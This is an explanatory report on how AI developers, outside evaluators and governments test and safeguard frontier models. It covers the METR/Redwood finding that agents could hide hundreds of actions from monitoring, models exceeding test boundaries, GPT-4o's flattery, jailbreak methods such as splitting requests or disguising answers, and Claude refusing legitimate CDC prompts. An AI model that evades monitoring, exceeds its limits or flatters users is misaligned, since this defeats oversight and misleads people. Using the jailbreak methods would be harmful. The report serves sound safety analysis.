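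Competition gives a developer a reason not to pause. A pause delays its next product, while some of the risk of continuing falls on people outside the company. OpenAI paused twice and cancelled a release, so a developer can resist this pressure. But OpenAI made those decisions itself, and it could resume whenever it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

Outside investigators can find problems that insiders miss. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

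Investigators invited by a developer are not necessarily fully independent. For the July inquiry, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But the agreement excluded from the inquiry how well the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation had worked, so the account of when OpenAI's staff noticed the problem, and why they let the test continue, comes mainly from OpenAI. METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting decisions.

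According to The Decoder, METR wants deeper access for future inquiries, so that investigators can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This access wouldn't give them control over a live run, so it wouldn't slow down an emergency stop. The risk of leaks is a more serious objection, since each additional person with access could reveal credentials or trade secrets. Working on the developer's premises, as METR did, reduces that risk, but it also lets the developer decide who gets in, unless the law requires otherwise.

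## What academics and outside evaluators can test

Few outsiders get as much access to a model as METR had in the Hugging Face inquiry. Most people who test a closed model have only an ordinary account and whatever the developer has published. How much testers can prove depends heavily on their access.

### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that auditors need to do more than question a model. At the time, auditors of leading systems mostly had "black-box" access, meaning they could send requests and read the answers. The paper compares this with access to the weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer), and with access to documents, code and data. It concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had,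 because readers need this information to interpret the results properly.

Even so, evaluators can answer some questions by querying a model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, faults that anyone with access to the product could have discovered. OpenAI then went back to the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount in their paper on open-weight models.

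*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats query access as the minimum an auditor should have, because queries give concrete evidence about a particular system. The paper overstates the case when it claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's specific settings. A developer can also change a hosted model the day after the test. And when a model gives no dangerous answer, a tester with only query access can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or sits behind a filter that blocked the reply.

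The host has to switch off the filter to rule out its effect on a test. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) describes some outside cybersecurity tests of the company's models that use lowered safeguards. With the developer's filters off, an evaluator could measure how often an unreleased model attacks systems outside its assignment by running the same task many times in a simulated network and counting the attacks. The evaluator could then repeat the test with an older model for comparison.

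If the new model completed more attacks, it would be either more inclined to make them or better at them, and the evaluator couldn't tell which from the count alone. The evaluator also couldn't use the count to determine how often a public product with its filters on would complete attacks. Running such a test would require the developer's cooperation, because the developer holds the unreleased weights and runs the filters on its own servers.

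Testing an unfiltered model can be dangerous. OpenAI disclosed that models had exceeded the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. An evaluator that asks for weaker safeguards therefore needs its own strongly isolated test environment.

Switching off the filters doesn't remove the refusals that post-training put into the weights. Fine-tuning can remove them and show what a determined attacker might get out of the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC said it would need to fine-tune the model itself, and to test the final version, before it could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators can sometimes fine-tune a model without a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that weakened a model's safeguards through a developer's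 own fine-tuning service. If the model still fails at a dangerous task after fine-tuning, the evaluator may have used poor data or stopped training too soon.

A researcher who has a model's weights can examine its internal activations. In one common test, the researcher records the activations while the model processes true and false statements, trains a small classifier to tell the two apart from the activations alone, and then tries it on new statements. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about which statements are true. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher alters the activations and checks whether the answers change. The researcher can also use the weights to calculate which prompts are most likely to get past the model's refusals. None of these methods shows which training documents or rewards produced a behaviour.

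For that, an evaluator needs the developer's records and training data. Documents also let an outsider check the company's reasoning. In May 2026 METR published a review of the section of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Questioning the model would not have exposed this weakness. But a reviewer of documents may miss the most important facts, because the company may never have written them down or may not hand them over.

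### What universities contribute

Universities train few of the leading models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023. This is in large part because universities have less computing power. O'Brien and colleagues used 128 chips for each of their training runs, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses.

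Academics can still develop methods that others use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for outside assessors that covers both how an organisation built a system and how the system performs. Assessors first map who is responsible for what at each stage. They then interview those people, score the system against a list of good practices and recommend improvements. The researchers tried the procedure on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their views. These were early trials on systems much simpler than a leading chatbot, and the procedure requires the organisation to let assessors interview its staff.

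Academics also criticise evaluations. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because tests of several interacting models have more sources of variation. A university researcher usually risks less by saying this than a testing firm that needs a developer's permission for its next project. But some academics are not fully independent, because they rely on developers for subsidised access.

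Universities also train many of the people whom developers, evaluators and government institutes hire. This gives universities some influence over how the industry tests its models, but a graduate who joins a developer may no longer be free to publish the results.

Some universities make their own models. In 2025 the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, released Apertus, a language model with open weights and documented training data and methods. With the training data and code, which developers of open-weight models usually don't release, researchers can look for the source of a behaviour by searching the training documents or by training a small model without some of them.

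Most academic work on the inside of models uses ordinary open-weight models. Researchers need to read and alter the activations, which developers of closed models generally don't let the public do. A downloaded model also stays the same, so another group can repeat an experiment years later, and no company can end the work by closing an account. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system close to the most capable ones. They also cite estimates that open-weight models lag the leaders by only 6 to 12 months. Findings from open-weight models may still not apply to a closed model with different training, and academics usually can't check whether they do.

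### What developers allowed in 2026

METR once described its early testing for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal, with no formal commitment to give it access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, however, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR also reviewed unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside these companies, and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their unpublished evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

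METR also tested safeguards that it could not have reached with only a customer's account. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

Governments don't necessarily get better access than a nonprofit. In April the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the safeguards for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI and testers it had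 chosen for the claim that the released version was better than the one AISI had tested.

### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI kept their pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside his company and said that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to give evaluators employee-like access. Both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for an outside auditor or evaluator.

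As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six members have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand.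 METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ a good deal.

| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
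| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it may talk to freely |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is not settled |
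| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case, but not yet for every evaluator, since SecureBio can't publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic says it keeps the right to approve publications while a new evaluator learns how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

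OpenAI has given outsiders valuable access, including to unreleased models and training data, but less than its employees have. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That is a serious omission, because the July incident involved staff decisions as well as model behaviour.

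### Legal risk, dependence, secrecy and leaks

Researchers who test a closed model in ways its terms forbid risk losing their accounts, and possibly being sued, unless they have an agreement with the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Developers could let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or offer an independent appeal when they close an account.

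A safe harbour seems well worth offering for query-based tests. Criminals might pose as researchers, but vetting reduces this risk, and the developer's promise covers only people who follow the rules, so it could still act against someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm. A safe harbour doesn't give researchers the weights or documents, and a developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

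It wouldn't protect a developer's own staff either. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

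Evaluators with formal access depend on the company they test. Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free access and computing credits from developers. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that publishes harsh findings could still lose its access. A law or an independent body that assigned evaluators would address that risk better than any rule about fees.

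Companies also decide much of what the public learns. Apollo can't publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that a company under investigation shouldn't have the final say on so much of the inquiry. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Apollo's right to describe what is missing partly answers this objection because it warns readers about gaps in a report, but they still can't judge the missing evidence.

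Developers set these limits mainly because evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor. Companies and evaluators have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at another company while embedded at one. Anthropic instead separates the embedded team from METR's other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on different projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. That seems better than having an employee in the room, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly.

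Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In 2025 one American bank regulator found that intruders had reached emails containing highly sensitive information about banks. In July 2026 three American agencies announced a plan under which examiners may read the most sensitive files on the bank's premises or through its systems without taking copies. The agencies didn't cite a particular event, but Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* suggests the breach may have been part of the reason. AI developers could use the same arrangement for details such as model architecture, which Anthropic currently generally withholds from METR. The comparison fails on a more important point, because a bank can't refuse to hand over what its examiners request, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated the access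 they would give.

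## Models served by their own developer

A developer that hosts its own model can add external safeguards at each step of processing a request, change them quickly, or withdraw the model.

### One request, from account to review

A programmer who asks an assistant to look for security flaws in software may be protecting her own company or preparing to break into another, and she could word the request the same way in either case.

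The developer can first apply controls to the account that sends the request. It can ask for a payment card or proof of identity, keep riskier functions for customers it has vetted, and limit how many requests an account sends. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. A rate limit slows such attacks, although an attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts or use stolen credentials.

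Next, a classifier checks the prompt for signs of harm. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The classifiers should let the programmer repair a known flaw but stop her from writing an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in). They should block the exploit even if her employer has authorised it, because Anthropic can't yet reliably tell authorised testers from criminals. Requests to look for flaws that other public models can find fall between these two cases. Anthropic means to allow many of these requests but knowingly blocks a large fraction as a margin for error.

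If the prompt passes, the model may still refuse because of its post-training. A classifier can also read the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway through. When this happens with Fable 5, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8.

A host can also make answers worse instead of blocking them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 did this at launch with questions about building cutting-edge AI. This seems like a poor safeguard for a public product, since a user will notice a refusal but may rely on a bad answer.

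Finally, the developer stores the exchange. Software can then search for patterns across conversations and accounts. Staff can examine what it flags, suspend an account or improve a classifier. Anthropic keeps exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days. By default its employees can't read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and each access goes into a log they can't alter.

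### What classifiers block and what they cost

Anthropic has published measurements for several generations of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

That version checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past it by breaking a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. Such tricks often made the model less useful. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%.

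The replacement evaluates each answer together with its prompt. It starts with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others, all built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

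| Design | Computing cost relative to separate checks | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

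The 3.5% is a share of the older safeguards' cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the older safeguards added roughly the 23.7% measured in 2025 to the model's running costs, the new ones would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because both the models and the classifiers had changed.

A refusal rate of 0.05% means one request in 2,000. Some of those requests were correctly refused, so the share of wrongly refused requests is lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 0.073% in their table is a fairer comparison and shows a much smaller improvement.

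To test the final design, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. They found one serious weakness, defined as a method that worked on more than five of the questions and gave at least half the detail of an unprotected model. It didn't work on all eight. At the oldest design's rate, the same number of attempts would have uncovered about four serious weaknesses. The final design is probably better, but one discovery is too few to establish by how much.

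The researchers all worked at Anthropic, and the paid testers weren't the strongest possible attackers. Experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Cybersecurity filters affect a larger number of ordinary users, because programmers have many innocent reasons to ask about flaws in code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, Anthropic claimed at Fable 5's launch that its classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry would trigger in under 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, but interrupting even a few per cent of sessions would disrupt a lot of work.

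The filters resisted attacks fairly well in tests before launch. Quartz (2026) reports that testers in a bug bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

### Withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o

A classifier trained to recognise weapons questions won't detect that a model has become too agreeable, as GPT-4o did after OpenAI's April 2025 update. The updated model flattered users and also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

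OpenAI started the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the fault clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced the harm quickly. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version, and the move took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

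The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but people often like flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that could have confirmed their suspicion. It released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

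Because OpenAI controlled the serving software, it could repair within days a fault that its tests had missed. The same control had let it release the faulty update to its users in two days. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, so many users had no way of knowing why their assistant had changed.

### Tiers of access

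A host can offer different customers different versions of the same model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong classifiers, and Mythos 5, which has fewer classifiers, to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

In September, OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

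Access tiers let some security defenders use model abilities that would be dangerous in a public product. The developer decides who gets this access, and competent security testers outside the chosen group get less help. An attacker who takes over a trusted partner's account may reach the less restricted model.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

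The partial ban became a total one because one identity check was missing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to apply a future order only to the users it covers, but asking every user for a passport would seriously reduce users' privacy.

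The government's letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

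Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every other model it tested could write the demonstration. It therefore argued that the method gave attackers nothing new, and that suspending models over such narrow findings would halt almost every new release in the industry.

The public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in defending its product. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said little in response. When the government lifted the controls, he wrote that it had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension prevented little harm, but the government may have had to decide before anyone had made that comparison.

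Anthropic trained a new classifier, and says it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about 18 days after it went offline. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier.

Because Anthropic controlled access to the model, a single letter could cut off customers around the world in one evening. That makes hosted access useful to a government facing a real emergency, but it also makes an ill-founded order very disruptive. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process that is set out in law, open and based on technical facts. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same period Washington also asked OpenAI to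 limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Developers and governments also lacked a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The level depends on how far a method takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could learn the method. A method that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level whatever its other scores. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably have received the lowest level, so governments should examine the scale carefully before relying on it.

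### What stops working without stored data

Many businesses want zero data retention, under which the host checks their prompts and answers and then discards them. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models overrode some existing zero-retention agreements. The company argued that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, sessions and accounts. For instance, a spying campaign may consist of small tasks that each look harmless.

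| Safeguard | If the host keeps no conversations |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and tiers of access | Still work, using account records |
| Rate limits | Still work, using a count of requests |
| Classifiers on a single exchange | Still work, because they check it before it is discarded |
| Account suspension | Works after an immediate alert, but is harder to review or appeal |
| Detecting an attack spread over many sessions | Largely stops working |
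| Finding earlier uses of a newly discovered jailbreak | Stops working |
| Human review of suspected false alarms | Stops working unless the host keeps flagged exchanges |

A host can make exceptions to a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists exceptions for flagged content and legal holds. These exceptions preserve evidence of an obviously dangerous request, but not the harmless-looking parts of a larger attack.

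Customers had serious objections to the 30-day rule, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Many hold legal files, unpublished financial information or drug-safety reports that only certain people may see. If another company stores their data, they may also have to change contracts and notify their own customers.

Less than three months after the rule took effect, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offered a compromise. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any alert to the customer, without Anthropic's staff needing to read the logs. Anthropic planned to phase in the system from autumn 2026.

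Keeping Claude logs in the customer's cloud protects confidential data much better, but it moves part of the safety work to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team now has to handle the alerts. A large bank can probably do this well. The arrangement is weaker if the people receiving the alerts are misusing the model, so Anthropic needs to choose its customers carefully.

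Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no retention. In June it had cited the 30-day rule in defending the Fable 5 launch. It gave up some of that protection, at least temporarily, to meet commercial demand.

OpenAI has announced a different approach, Private Safety Processing, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. Any system that links one session to another has to store something, perhaps a risk score instead of the conversation. A score would reveal less about the customer but would also give an investigator less evidence.

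### Cut-offs and retired models

The ability to suspend a customer is a useful safeguard, but it also gives the developer power over businesses built on its models. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the final date, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI also said it would not provide Cursor with future models.

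OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of use, citing earlier contract violations by Elon Musk's companies. Musk had admitted in court that his AI company xAI used outputs from OpenAI's models to train its own, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

That is a legitimate reason to distrust a customer. But OpenAI also offers its own coding agent, Codex, and had just fought a lawsuit brought by Musk. An outsider can't easily separate its concern about misuse from its commercial interests.

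Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business", The Indian Express reported in *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He also said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were discussing a resolution.

Cursor had other suppliers, including Anthropic, which promised continued support. Cursor's users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts for chat and some coding tasks, but not for autocomplete or background agents (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*). A small firm with a product built around one model would have a much harder time, because it might have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its safety tests on a model that behaves differently.

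Users can also lose access to a model when its developer retires it, even if nobody has broken a rule. The developer may have good reasons, since an old model occupies chips that a newer one could use and may have faults that later training corrected. But businesses lose a model they have tested, and researchers can no longer repeat their experiments on it.

Individuals can also lose something when a developer retires a model. OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o episode that many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and they may care as much about a model's manner as its abilities. Users got the earlier GPT-4o back in April 2025 because OpenAI still had it and chose to run it. After a model is retired, users depend on its developer to make that choice again. Long notice and a period in which both models run would make the change easier. Publishing a retired model's weights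 would let people keep it indefinitely, but without the external safeguards.

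## Models running on someone else's infrastructure

A developer can let another organisation run its model without publishing the weights. It may supply the model to a cloud company, which sells access to its own customers, or to a customer that runs the model on a network cut off from the internet. The developer still decides how to train the model, but its external safeguards work only if the organisation hosting the model agrees to run them.

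### What the developer gives up

When a cloud company runs a closed model, customers' prompts pass through the cloud company's machines. The contract and the design of the service determine whether the cloud company's staff may read the prompts and whether the developer receives any. The two companies also have to agree on who monitors for misuse, since nobody will if each assumes the other is doing it. The developer knows more about the model's weaknesses, while the cloud company usually knows more about the customer.

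Rules about stored data also depend on the host. When a model runs on another company's cloud, a retention rule like Anthropic's works only if someone there stores the exchanges and someone searches them.

Corrections can also take longer with an outside host, because the developer may have to supply another version and wait for the host to load it. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it ran the model itself. An outside host can, however, shut the model down without asking anyone.

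A contract can restore some of the developer's lost control, for example by requiring the host to report misuse or to install a new version within a set time. These rights are weaker than direct control because the developer must first learn of a breach and then rely on the host or a court to act.

On an isolated network, the developer can't receive even an automatic alert. The customer benefits because its prompts stay secret and the developer can't suddenly cut off its access. Claude Fable 5's customers lost the model in a single evening, which could not happen to a customer running its own isolated copy.

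The American military's use of Claude is unusually well documented, because Anthropic and the government have fought over it in two courts.

### Claude Gov's remaining safeguards

The Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models made for national security users, since March 2025. It gets the models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August 2026, describes three layers of protection in Anthropic's commercial product and how Claude Gov differs.

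| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes Claude follow human values and intentions more reliably | Anthropic tailors the models to government work |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic can't read; cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's ordinary rules | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic can enforce only as a contract |

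By January 2026, the policy for the department's platform partners allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

If an analyst used Claude Gov to compile profiles of thousands of Americans, the monitor might give those prompts high risk scores, but nobody at Anthropic would see them. Someone on the government's side would have to notice and report the government's own breach. If Anthropic found out, it could go to court or decline to supply another model, but it couldn't stop the analyst.

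When a model runs on someone else's infrastructure, training is the only safety measure that works without anyone's cooperation, but it can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask questions that a product for the general public should refuse. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice.

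The department accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

### How a contract clause became a ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of War began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

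Anthropic defended these two limits partly with what it knew about its model. It believed that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic had trained and tested the model, so a sensible customer would want to hear its judgement. On surveillance, it warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. That argument is about what the law ought to permit, and the department could fairly reply that a supplier shouldn't settle that question through a licence.

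The department's best argument was that a commander has to know in advance whether a tool will be available. Even a restriction that exists only on paper might lead a contractor who fears breaching it to hesitate or call a lawyer in the middle of an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would need to call the company in real time for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticises Judge Lin's August ruling for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

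This worry grew after an Anthropic executive made a remark to one of the department's software suppliers about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The department took the remark as a challenge. The record before the district court doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the morality of its use or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

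On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later observed that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Formal designations followed on 3 March.

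Civilian agencies acted quickly. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to stop its staff from using Claude. The Department of War gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, and Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months. A customer can always stop using a model, but it takes time to replace one that other software relies on.

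### What Anthropic could do to a running copy

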